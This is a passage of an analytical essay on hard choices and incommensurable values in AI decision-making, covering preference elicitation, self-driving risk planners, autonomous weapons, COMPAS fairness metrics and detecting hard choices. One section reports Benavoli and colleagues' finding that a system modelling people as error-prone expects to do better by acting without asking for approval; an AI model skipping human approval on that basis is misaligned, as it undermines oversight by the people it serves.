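Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, searched the same transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, and discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in 8 interviews they found signs on at least two of the three pairs. The count of 18 is generous, since people often hedge in ordinary conversation and Keswani and colleagues had picked two of the pairs because they were difficult.

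### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si also offer a theory of what forced answers leave out. In their model, one person has several weighted priorities, such as saving as many people as possible, protecting family and treating groups fairly, but can't always combine them into a verdict.

For each pair of options, the model adds up the weighted reasons for each option separately. If the total on both sides is small, the person is *indifferent*, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the total is large and the two sides are close, the person is in *conflict*, as when it will hit either their mother or a thousand strangers. In one set of simulations, Flanigan and Si count a total below 0.25 as indifference. Above that, they count it as conflict if the difference is less than a quarter of the total. With those thresholds and some invented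 numbers for Raz's careers, the model gives these results:

| First option against second | Reasons for the first | Reasons for the second | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law against the clarinet | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Conflict |
| Law with a raise against law | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | The first is better |
| Law with a raise against the clarinet | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.15 | Conflict |
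| Sparing the bag against sparing the sandwich | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Indifference |

The first three rows are the judgments in the small-improvement test, and two separate tallies are enough to reproduce them. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the tallies. The clarinet is ahead by 0.10 before the raise and behind by 0.15 afterwards, so the model would treat the raise as enough to decide the choice against the clarinet.

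Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to Bradley-Terry when both thresholds are zero and every priority can be applied to each case separately. Their model doesn't explain why a choice is hard, though. A follower of Raz, Broome or Chang could accept the table and still disagree about what "conflict" means.

Flanigan and Si call priorities *inseparable* if they can't be applied to one case at a time. Suppose a system has two identical goods to hand out, one after the other, and each must go to Ann or Bob. An egalitarian wants them to get one each, so would give the first good to whoever won't get the second. An egalitarian who gives equal weight to Ann and Bob getting the second has no reason to favour either for the first, so we can't learn about their egalitarianism by asking who should get the first good.

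Suppose the person answering is related to Ann, and puts 90 percent of the weight on equality and 10 percent on family. Equality cancels out of both questions, so the answers lean towards Ann both times, and the system learns to give Ann everything. By the person's own weights, that rule scores 0.10, while giving Ann and Bob one good each would score 0.95. Neither more questions of this kind nor a better analysis would reveal the mistake, because someone who cared only about family would give the same pattern of answers.

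The reasons cancel exactly only in special cases. The cancellation also assumes that people give equal weight to every way the other cases could be decided, whereas a real egalitarian who expects Bob to be passed over elsewhere would probably favour Bob here. Even when the reasons don't cancel exactly, the answers can still mislead. If someone thinks that Ann should get 55 percent of the goods and Bob 45 percent, their answers will lean towards Ann each time, and the learned rule will again give Ann both.

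One remedy is to ask people about whole policies, as in the lung committee's simulations. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words first, then using comparisons to estimate the weights. This could reveal an egalitarian whose answers look like favouritism, though comparisons alone still couldn't measure a priority that cancels out completely. Someone would also have to turn a phrase like "be fair to everyone" into a formula, and there are usually several reasonable ways to do that.

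### What an "undecided" button is worth

To measure how much forcing people to answer distorts the learned weights, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with known true weights on five features. Software chose each question to be as informative as possible. When the simulated people were undecided but had to answer, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights were 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error.

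Decisions based on those weights lost at most 2.6 percent of the value at stake on average, but between 17 and 39 percent in the worst case, depending on how people had resolved their indecision. A designer who checks only average performance could easily miss the worst-case losses.

Letting people say they were undecided made learning the weights much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. With forced answers it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Discarding the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34. An undecided answer can narrow down the weights considerably because it shows that the two sides are close, whereas a forced answer shows only which side is ahead. A single "undecided" option worked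 almost as well as having people say whether they were indifferent or in conflict.

Forced answers did better only when people were undecided about most things. The comparison favors forced answers because it assumes that even very undecided people respond in an orderly way.

The gain will probably be smaller with real people. The simulated learner was told what kind of indecision to expect, while the people who chose the coin in McElfresh and colleagues' surveys seem to have done so for various reasons. Flanigan and Si also note that people might overuse the button to avoid the effort of deciding. But adding the option to a survey takes little effort, and their results suggest that a few dozen questions per person could be enough.

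### Rational people who look irrational

Forced answers can also make a person look less competent than they are. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who has two utility functions and no fixed way of combining them. When forced to choose, this person combines the two with a weight that varies slightly each time.

Suppose option X scores 10 on the first function and 0 on the second, and option Y scores 0 and 10. If the weight on the first function averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the person will pick X about 69 percent of the time. An observer who assumes a single utility function will conclude that X is better and that the person chooses wrongly almost a third of the time. Yet this person would never pick an option that was worse on both functions.

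In Benavoli and colleagues' model, mistaking incomparability for error affects whether a system asks for human approval. If the system is certain about what someone wants and models them as prone to mistakes, it expects to do better by acting without asking. When people can report that two options are incomparable, a rational person no longer looks error-prone, so the system doesn't have this reason to act without asking.

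Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of training on human preferences is "flawed from the start". Their result doesn't support so strong a claim, because they don't show how often the people who rate chatbot answers face incomparable options. The result also depends on the weight varying at random, but Boerstler and colleagues' participants mostly repeated their earlier picks, even on controversial questions. Someone who settles on one weight and sticks to it will look perfectly rational, and the system will then wrongly treat a settled habit as a firm exchange rate between values.

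Developers could check for the pattern that Benavoli and colleagues describe, because the apparent errors should occur only when each option is better in some respect. The kidney data are consistent with this, since people hardly ever wavered when one patient was better on nearly every feature. But those pairs also had the largest gaps in score, so ordinary carelessness when scores are close would produce much the same result.

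### Norms in place of preferences

A more radical response is to stop using preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that a utility function may misrepresent values that are incommensurable. They propose aligning each system with norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A system that allocates kidneys would then follow norms for allocating kidneys rather than weights inferred from choices that survey participants made under pressure.

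This approach works well for the case of the patient who has four drinks a week. People could agree on a norm that small differences in drinking don't count, which would stop a tie-breaker from becoming a weight. Almost all of Keswani and colleagues' participants already ruled out race, gender and religion without being asked.

But norms conflict too, as Wang replies. Doctors should help the sickest patients first, and they should also use scarce organs where they will do the most good. When the sickest patient would gain only two years from a kidney and a healthier one would gain twenty, agreeing on the system's role doesn't settle who should get the kidney. The lung committee and the Board that overruled it had the same role in mind but still disagreed about how much distance should count. Agreed norms can reduce the number of values a system has to weigh, but its designers still have to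 decide what it does when two of those norms favour different patients.

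## Driving, war and the courts: trade-offs that resist a common metric

Nearly everyone accepts that drivers shouldn't endanger other people, commanders shouldn't cause excessive harm to civilians, and judges should treat like cases alike. But these norms don't include a rate for trading one value against another, so drivers, commanders and judges have had to decide for themselves how much risk, harm or unequal treatment is too much. In driving, war and criminal justice, people have also tried to replace part of that judgment with a number.

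### Driving: who carries the risk

A driver overtaking a cyclist decides how much time to save, how much room to leave the cyclist and how close to come to oncoming traffic. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) point out in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that people do this mostly by instinct.

A self-driving car's planner has to calculate this trade-off, using the weighted score for safety, comfort and progress described earlier. Wang reports the view that the ethics of automated driving is really about how ordinary driving spreads risk. Giving the cyclist an extra half metre of room moves the car half a metre closer to an oncoming lorry. If the safety term covers only the car's passengers, the planner will reduce their risk by increasing the cyclist's. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises earlier work for ignoring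 how risk differs between road users, and proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's point of view.

Geisslinger and two of the same colleagues had argued in 2021 that the ethics of driving should be about distributing risk, with trolley problems as a rare special case. Their planner puts this into practice in four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
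2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk* is allowed only if there is nothing better.
3. It calculates a cost for each path at the highest available level, adding up risk, comfort and mobility. If no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
4. The car follows the cheapest path for one time step, and the planner starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates harm from the speeds and masses of those involved and from the angle and area of impact, using American crash data. It ignores age, gender and damage to property. Geisslinger and colleagues decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, but their formula cannot leave the two unranked. Its harm score is the probability of an injury that is serious or worse, so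 the planner counts them as equal.

The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

- The *Bayes principle* favours a low average risk.
- The *equality principle* favours small differences in risk between people.
- The *maximin principle* favours paths on which the worst harm anyone could suffer is as small as possible, however unlikely that harm is.
- The *responsibility principle* gives less weight to the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

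Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways, with these invented risks per 100,000 manoeuvres:

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Swing out | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The Bayes principle alone favours staying close, because the average risk is lower. If equality has more than about a fourteenth of the Bayes principle's weight, the two together favour swinging out. Many people would approve of swinging out, since it lowers the cyclist's risk from 8 to 3.

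The equality principle can also make things worse for someone without helping anyone. Suppose two people face a risk of 2 each and a third faces none. The average risk is 1.33 and so is the average difference, for a total of 2.67. An otherwise identical path that also exposes the third person to a risk of 2 raises the average to 2 but lowers the difference to 0, for a total of 2. With equal weights, the planner will choose to endanger the third person, as long as the worst possible harm is no greater. Geisslinger and colleagues designed the responsibility principle so that the planner never raises a responsible person's risk for no benefit, but the equality principle has no such safeguard. A designer could fix this by discarding paths that aren't Pareto-efficient before comparing totals.

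Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, giving every principle the same weight. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, the car was about as safe as with the selfish planner, and other road users were much safer, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Harm in simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, except that pedestrians and cyclists were harmed about as much as with the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to unavoidable errors in estimating risk. The planner seems to redistribute risk as intended, but the evidence that it protects cyclists from injury is weak.

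The simulation also left out responsibility, because the other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. Responsibility is probably the most controversial of the four principles. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker, and Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the car often won't know which.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a social consensus among all road users, and they suggest that countries, or even individuals, might choose differently. Letting individuals choose would be a mistake if it means letting passengers choose, because cyclists bear much of the risk. Geisslinger and colleagues note that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them regardless of the harm to others.

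Such a planner benefits society by making the trade-off visible. Speed limits already imply a judgment about how much danger is acceptable in order to get somewhere, but hardly anyone states it as a number. With a planner, a regulator can ask what the number is and test what happens when it changes.

### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. The eighth deals with true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The commission held that these depend on the particular situation, so nobody can standardise them or program a response that is beyond ethical question. In its example, a driver who kills one person to save several would be acting unlawfully but might not be to blame, and a court can take the circumstances into account afterwards. The commission doubted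 that anyone could turn such verdicts into a general rule beforehand.

The ninth rule bans distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and bans offsetting victims against one another. This fits German constitutional law. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not deliberately kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, no matter how many would be saved.

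Yet general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the same rule. The commission also said that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. A planner that only minimised total risk could break this requirement by steering towards a bystander.

Geisslinger and colleagues think their approach fits the code because redistributing small risks differs from choosing a victim. The difference is real for each person at the time, since everyone on the road faces some risk and may benefit if the total falls. But across millions of journeys, a planner that shifts risk from cyclists to passengers will predictably lead to fewer dead cyclists and more dead passengers than one that doesn't. Someone who rejects all offsetting of lives should therefore doubt risk weights too. The more plausible position is that offsetting is acceptable when nobody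 knows who the victims will be and each road user could reasonably accept the rule.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm
- takes account of the importance of what is at stake when some harm is unavoidable, giving human life the highest priority
- does not weigh lives by personal characteristics when danger to one life or another is unavoidable.

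The act thus ranks life above property without setting an exchange rate between them. This priority is workable because it applies only to harm the car can't avoid. If it applied to every decision, the car could never drive, since any journey puts someone's life at a slight risk. The third condition prevents a car from favouring a young pedestrian over an old one, but it leaves open whether the car may steer towards one person to avoid five.

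If the engineers leave out a rule for dilemmas, either the ordinary planner's weights or chance will determine what the car does. The commission was right that no program can be beyond ethical question, but manufacturers still have to choose one.

### War: civilian harm and military advantage

Before an attack, a commander, often with a legal adviser, has to compare the civilian deaths, injuries and property damage it may cause with what it is expected to achieve. The rule of *proportionality*, set out in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

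No single unit measures both civilian deaths and military advantage. Deaths can be counted, but the advantage depends on the plan an attack belongs to. Destroying a bridge may delay an enemy brigade by a day, which could decide a battle or make no difference. Estimating how many of the attacker's soldiers an attack will save would put both sides in terms of lives, but the law sets no limit on how many civilians may die for each soldier saved. The people harmed are also usually not the people who get the advantage.

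Many cases are still easy. Destroying a full apartment block to kill one sentry is clearly excessive, and destroying a tank in an empty desert clearly isn't. People bring different priorities to the difficult cases in between. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh military advantage against civilian injury differently. It proposed using the judgment of a "reasonable military commander".

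The Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar approach in 2003 in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Judges assess what the commander could have foreseen, not just how many people died. The statute of the International Criminal Court is more lenient because it makes an attack a crime only if the harm would be "clearly" excessive.

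This standard allows a range of decisions. Two reasonable commanders can disagree about an attack without either breaking the law, much as two permissible rankings can order the same options differently. The standard also assumes a person whose reasoning a court can examine. If an autonomous weapon makes the comparison, the court can only ask whether the people who launched it could have anticipated what it would do.

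Armed forces have used numerical thresholds to manage these decisions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that year that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes, and that all of them got approval. The threshold determined who had to approve a strike, not whether the expected civilian deaths were proportionate.

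If an autonomous weapon decided whether to attack only by a limit on expected civilian deaths, it would ignore the military value of the target. Suppose the limit is five. The weapon could kill four civilians to destroy one parked supply truck, but it couldn't attack a missile launcher about to fire on a city if it expected six civilian deaths. The expected number also leaves out how the risk is spread, since a 1 percent chance of killing 400 people counts the same as certainly killing four.

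A designer could set a separate limit for each type of target, perhaps zero for a truck and ten for a launcher. This is better, but it amounts to a table of exchange rates, and the right rate for a launcher changes with the situation. A launcher that is out of fuel and surrounded is worth much less than one about to fire.

There are good arguments for supervising people with thresholds. Planners have to make an estimate, similar strikes get consistent treatment, and a senior official is answerable for the worst cases. The main danger is that staff come to treat any strike below the threshold as permitted. A threshold therefore works much better as a trigger for further scrutiny than as permission to attack.

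### What governments agreed in Geneva

Draft international rules on autonomous weapons rely on human judgment and don't set a casualty ratio. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of that December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that attacks comply with the law, including the rule of proportionality. It placed legal obligations on states and people, not machines, and said a human should assess them.

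The draft also listed ways to make such an assessment possible. States should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. A weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly through learning, and people should be able to deactivate it in time.

These limits avoid some of the trade-offs. A commander can't predict every attack a weapon might make over a month in a busy city. But if the weapon may attack only armoured vehicles, in a small unpopulated area, for two hours, the commander can judge beforehand whether the operation as a whole is proportionate, and most of those attacks will involve no civilian harm to weigh.

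The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further in a working paper (ICRC, 2026), which recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the others to be used only against military objectives "by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a military objective only when fighters use it. These limits would remove many of the cases that require the most judgment, but would also rule out some lawful attacks.

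According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair told a later meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but complains that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, which the December draft had mentioned alongside legal ones, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of explainability and traceability matters here because a court can hardly judge what a commander should have foreseen if nobody can reconstruct why the weapon attacked.

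States also disagree about what "human judgment" commits them to. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's representative said that references to it create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control. A commander might satisfy that reading by approving either a two-hour operation or a much longer, less predictable one.

The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the 128 countries that belong to the convention agreed to start work on an international instrument over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". Most countries had favoured a legally binding agreement, but some with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to limit themselves. Campaigners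 called the outcome "watered-down" because it sets out no clear path to a binding instrument, which is a fair complaint if the aim was a treaty. For now, the rule of proportionality is the same for an autonomous weapon as for any other.

### Courts: when the judge doesn't know which rule is right

When judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial or how long a sentence should be, they have to balance public safety against the defendant's liberty and also treat defendants alike. Many American courts now give them a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS, the best-known scoring tool, became controversial partly because its developer wouldn't disclose how it calculates the scores. In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, provided that the scores didn't determine the sentence.

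Defenders of automated decisions argue that people have a right to a better decision, whether or not a human makes it. They would fix a biased machine, and use a judge if the machine still made worse decisions. Critics reply that a court owes a defendant an explanation, and that complex software can't accurately explain how it reached its decision.

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) argues that both sides overlook *normative uncertainty*, uncertainty about what one ought to do even when the facts are clear. The title refers to Hercules, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge. Real judges are often unsure which theory of judging is correct, including how far to follow a precedent they think is wrong.

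This weakens the critics' argument about explanations. According to Cox, a judge who responds rationally to such uncertainty won't usually give an explanation that matches how they reached the decision either. For example, a judge might think the defendant should probably win, but rule for the plaintiff because wrongly ruling for the defendant would be a much worse mistake. The written opinion would normally explain why the plaintiff should win and leave out the hedging.

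Cox next considers the argument for better decisions. Anyone building an automated judge, which Cox calls "Chief Justice Robot", seems to need to pick the most plausible theory and program it. Two examples show what can go wrong when the judge is unsure which of two theories is correct.

| Ruling | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Case I** | *51 percent likely* | *49 percent likely* |
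| For the plaintiff | Acceptable | Right |
| For the defendant | Acceptable | A mistake |
| **Case II** | *90 percent likely* | *10 percent likely* |
| For the plaintiff | A minor mistake | Right |
| For the defendant | Right | A huge mistake |

In Case I, a robot that follows only the first theory might rule for the defendant, although ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable whichever theory is true. In Case II, the robot will rule for the defendant, and so run a 10 percent risk of a huge mistake to avoid a minor one.

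Cox is right that picking a favourite theory is a bad way to deal with doubt. But the examples don't show that a machine has to pick one. A programmer could give the robot both theories and have it choose any ruling that is at least as good as the alternative under both and better under one, which would settle Case I.

Case II is harder, and it brings back the problem of a common unit. If the huge mistake is 100 times as bad as the minor one, ruling for the defendant has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the plaintiff. If it is only 5 times as bad, the expected losses are 0.5 and 0.9, and the defendant should win. The calculation needs a common scale for mistakes under different theories. Cox acknowledges that the theories may not share one, and that nobody has solved this problem. So human judges have no method that the robot lacks, but they are free to treat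 each case separately.

Cox therefore thinks the debate should be about the *scope of choice*, meaning how much to decide at once. One can plan a week's meals in advance or choose each meal separately. Ordinary software settles many cases in advance, whereas a judge can wait to see each new case before deciding it. Suppose two defendants differ in a way that matters only under the theory the programmers rejected. A judge who still has some confidence in that theory may have good reason to treat them differently, but the software will treat them the same.

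This also applies to hard choices, which are distinct from doubt. If two theories of judging are on a par, further thought can't discover the correct one, because there isn't one. Programming one of them into every courtroom would then turn a permissible choice into a fixed policy for thousands of people. *Tragic Incommensurability and Legal Judgment* argues that denying on principle that such conflicts exist would deprive the law of something important, and that democratic procedures for reaching consensus can't entirely remove them.

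Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks that even a correct automated sentence lacks a human judge who understands what the punishment, such as life in prison, means for a human life and who takes responsibility for it. The person sentenced deserves such a judge. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight and considers it part of respecting the person's dignity. People who hand over such decisions also lose some of their own capacity to take responsibility.

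This objection doesn't depend on the machine's error rate, so more accurate software won't resolve it. But it describes what a good judge does, and as Cox notes, a human official can treat someone as a number too. A judge who spends three minutes on a bail hearing and follows the score bears very little of the decision's moral weight. Susienka's argument is therefore strongest for long prison sentences, where courts can take the time, and it supports improving human hearings as much as keeping machines out of them.

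### Two measures of a fair risk score

ProPublica's investigation *Machine Bias* (2016) examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45 percent of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The developer replied that the score was fair because a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both measures of fairness are reasonable, but they can conflict for simple arithmetical reasons.

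In a hypothetical example, the tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group, 50 percent will reoffend, and in the second, 20 percent will. The tool has the same *precision* and *miss rate* for both groups. Its precision is 0.8, which means that 80 percent of the people it flags as high risk reoffend. Its miss rate is 0.2, which means that it fails to flag 20 percent of those who reoffend.

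| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

Someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a false flag in the first group as in the second. Nobody needs to have programmed a bias for this to happen. If b is the share of a group that reoffends, then

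false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate).

This follows from the definitions. The tool correctly flags a share b × (1 − miss rate) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision false ones, which is a quarter here. Dividing the share falsely flagged by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − b, gives the false-positive rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the second.

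When b differs between the groups, the other three quantities can't all be equal unless the tool makes no false flags at all or never flags a reoffender. So making the false-positive rates equal has a cost:

- The tool could falsely flag 160 people in the second group instead of 40. Both false-positive rates would be 20 percent, but a flag in the second group would be right only half the time.
- It could flag only 125 people in the first group, 25 of them by mistake. Both false-positive rates would be 5 percent and precision would still be 80 percent, but the tool would miss 400 of the first group's 500 reoffenders.

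A more accurate tool would reduce the conflict by making fewer mistakes of every kind. But as long as it makes any mistakes, someone has to choose which measures to equalise. Replacing the tool with a judge doesn't remove that choice, because the same identity holds for a judge's decisions, and the tool only makes the rates easier to calculate.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result in 2016 for scores that give probabilities. They considered three conditions. A score of 70 percent should mean a 70 percent chance of reoffending in every group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of people who don't. No score can meet all three unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

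Goodman applies this result to an algorithm that recommends job candidates. He cites a survey that lists more than 21 definitions of algorithmic fairness. One, for example, requires men and women to have the same chance of being recommended, and another forbids the algorithm from using a candidate's sex. Goodman considers fairness an *essentially contested concept*, which means that people can keep disagreeing about it with good arguments on every side. He concludes that certain definitions are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them.

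Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the fairness conditions conflict, but this doesn't establish that they are on a par, because two conditions can conflict even when one is clearly more important. For example, a rule requiring the same number of false flags in each group, regardless of group size, would also conflict with these conditions, and nobody would call it on a par with them. Persistent disagreement doesn't establish parity either, since each side may be certain that its own definition of fairness is better.

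Goodman's claim needs something like the small-improvement test. Suppose a court can't say whether a tool with equal precision is fairer than one with equal false-positive rates. The first tool is then improved slightly, so that its false-positive rates are closer together but its precision is still equal. If the court still can't rank the two, they weren't equally fair to begin with. That result seems likely, but Goodman doesn't run the test, and the court's "I can't tell" might only show ignorance.

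The right measure of fairness also depends on what courts do with the defendants a tool flags. If those defendants go to jail before trial, a false flag does great harm, and there is a strong case for caring most about false-positive rates. If they get help finding work and housing, the people the tool misses lose out. Definitions of fairness that look impossible to rank in general may be easy to rank for a particular use, so courts should decide what they will do with a score before they choose a measure of its fairness.

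Goodman argues persuasively that when no ranking is available, somebody should openly commit to a definition of fairness. Goodman suspects that organisations have made little use of fairness research because they are reluctant to make that commitment. Without it, the tool will still satisfy some measures and violate others, but no one will have to defend the result.

### Speed, frequency and reversibility

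The case for a rule made in advance is different in each field:

| | Time available | How often the choice comes up | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Fractions of a second | Constantly, in every car | A small shift in risk, but not a crash |
| War | Seconds against an incoming missile, days for a planned strike | It varies with the campaign | An order to attack, until the weapon hits |
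| Courts | Minutes for bail, months for a trial | Once or a few times per defendant, with many defendants | A ruling, but not time already spent in prison |

The strongest reason for rules in driving is that decisions must be quick. No one can deliberate while a child runs into the road, and human drivers rely on rules of thumb too. Cox's example is the "Squirrel Rule", which says not to swerve for squirrels because you will end up in a ditch. A car programmed with this rule may do badly with a kangaroo, but it may still be safer overall than a driver who swerves for squirrels. Driving also differs from judging because a good driver tries to avoid dilemmas, while a court exists partly to resolve them.

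In war, the time available for a decision depends on the operation. A ship's defences against missiles must act within seconds, and at sea there may be no civilians nearby. A planned strike on a building in a city usually leaves time for a person to assess proportionality, so speed is a poor reason for leaving that assessment to a weapon. Susienka likewise distinguishes weapons and cars from judging, where decisions are rarely too urgent for a human to make.

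How often a choice comes up affects how easily people can correct a bad rule. Cars drive so many miles that a manufacturer can see whether a new weight has led to more injured cyclists, and change the weight if it has. Courts also handle many cases, but they get one-sided evidence about their mistakes. If a released defendant reoffends, the court may learn of it through a new arrest, but if the court jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nothing reveals the mistake. A court that detained everyone with a high risk score would have no direct way to measure how many of them it had detained unnecessarily.

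## Whether a system can tell that a choice is hard

People usually notice when they face a hard choice. A judge who can't rank two sentences can take another day over them, and a doctor can ask a colleague. A system that doesn't notice will handle the case like any other. Wang calls this the *Identification Problem*. To solve it, an AI agent would have to distinguish hard choices both from choices where one option is better and from choices between equally good options. Wang argues that no current agent can. (How an agent could settle a hard choice once it had found one is a separate problem.)

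### Where a signal might come from

A weighted sum can't show that a choice is hard, because it always ranks the options or declares a tie. The size of the margin doesn't show this either. An option that scores 70.1 may be slightly better than one that scores 70, while options that score 90 and 40 may be impossible to rank if other weights would have been just as reasonable.

The Pareto-efficient set looks more promising because it excludes any option that is worse than another on some value and better on none, but many choices within the set are still easy. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are efficient if cake has any value, since preventing the Holocaust means going without the cake. Equally good options can also be efficient. A shopper may be exactly indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges,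 and both bundles are efficient because each has more of one fruit. Membership in the set therefore doesn't show whether a choice is a hard trade-off, an easy one or a tie.

A designer could also look at *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible outputs. With two options, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the model gives each 50 percent, and falls to about 0.47 bits when the split is 90 to 10. Wang points out that an even split can mean that the choice is hard, that the options are equally good, or that the model doesn't know enough about them.

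Wang concludes that choice behaviour alone can't reveal a hard choice. That is right about a single choice, but two follow-up questions would narrow down the cause:

| Why the split is even | After a small improvement to A | After the missing facts arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equally good | A wins | No facts were missing |
| The model lacks facts | Little change | One option usually wins |
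| The choice is hard | Little change | Little change |

The follow-up questions can't establish that a model faced a hard choice, because it would give the same answers if it were unsure how much each value matters or had overlooked the improvement.

A very uneven split doesn't prove that a choice is easy, either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares language models on moral scenarios. Older models such as Llama 2 often gave an action a probability between 25 and 75 percent, while newer and larger ones such as GPT-5.1 mostly gave very high or very low probabilities. According to the paper, this is probably because training on human preferences penalises non-committal answers. If so, this training has been removing one of the few signs that might reveal a hard choice.

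A model can also give firm answers for reasons unrelated to the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' choices between investment portfolios obey the axioms of utility theory, and found near-perfect completeness for most of them. But all except one of the open-weight models leaned towards whichever portfolio came first on the menu, and a model with that bias can pick the first of two identical portfolios without preferring it.

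### What goes wrong when a system can't tell

Wang describes three consequences for alignment, including the *blockage problem*, which affects any plan to make a system serve several values at once. Unless someone can defend one exact set of weights for those values, they will produce hard choices, and a system that can't recognise such choices will be misaligned with the people it serves. Wang exempts pure utilitarianism and John Rawls's strict priority order, but few people in the field want to build either into a machine.

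As Aumann's work showed, a system can rank every option and still never choose one that is worse than another, so "blockage" is too strong a word for this. But the system can't report the choice accurately or ask for help in the right cases.

The *untrustworthiness problem* concerns how people feel about such a system. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If the student had found this easy, we would suspect that something was wrong with him, and Wang thinks we would have similar doubts about an agent that never finds a choice hard. Wang may be right, but these feelings are easy to manipulate. A chatbot can write movingly about the student's agony and then recommend an option in the same way it would for an easy choice. Evidence that the system treats hard cases differently from easy ones would be a better reason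 to trust it.

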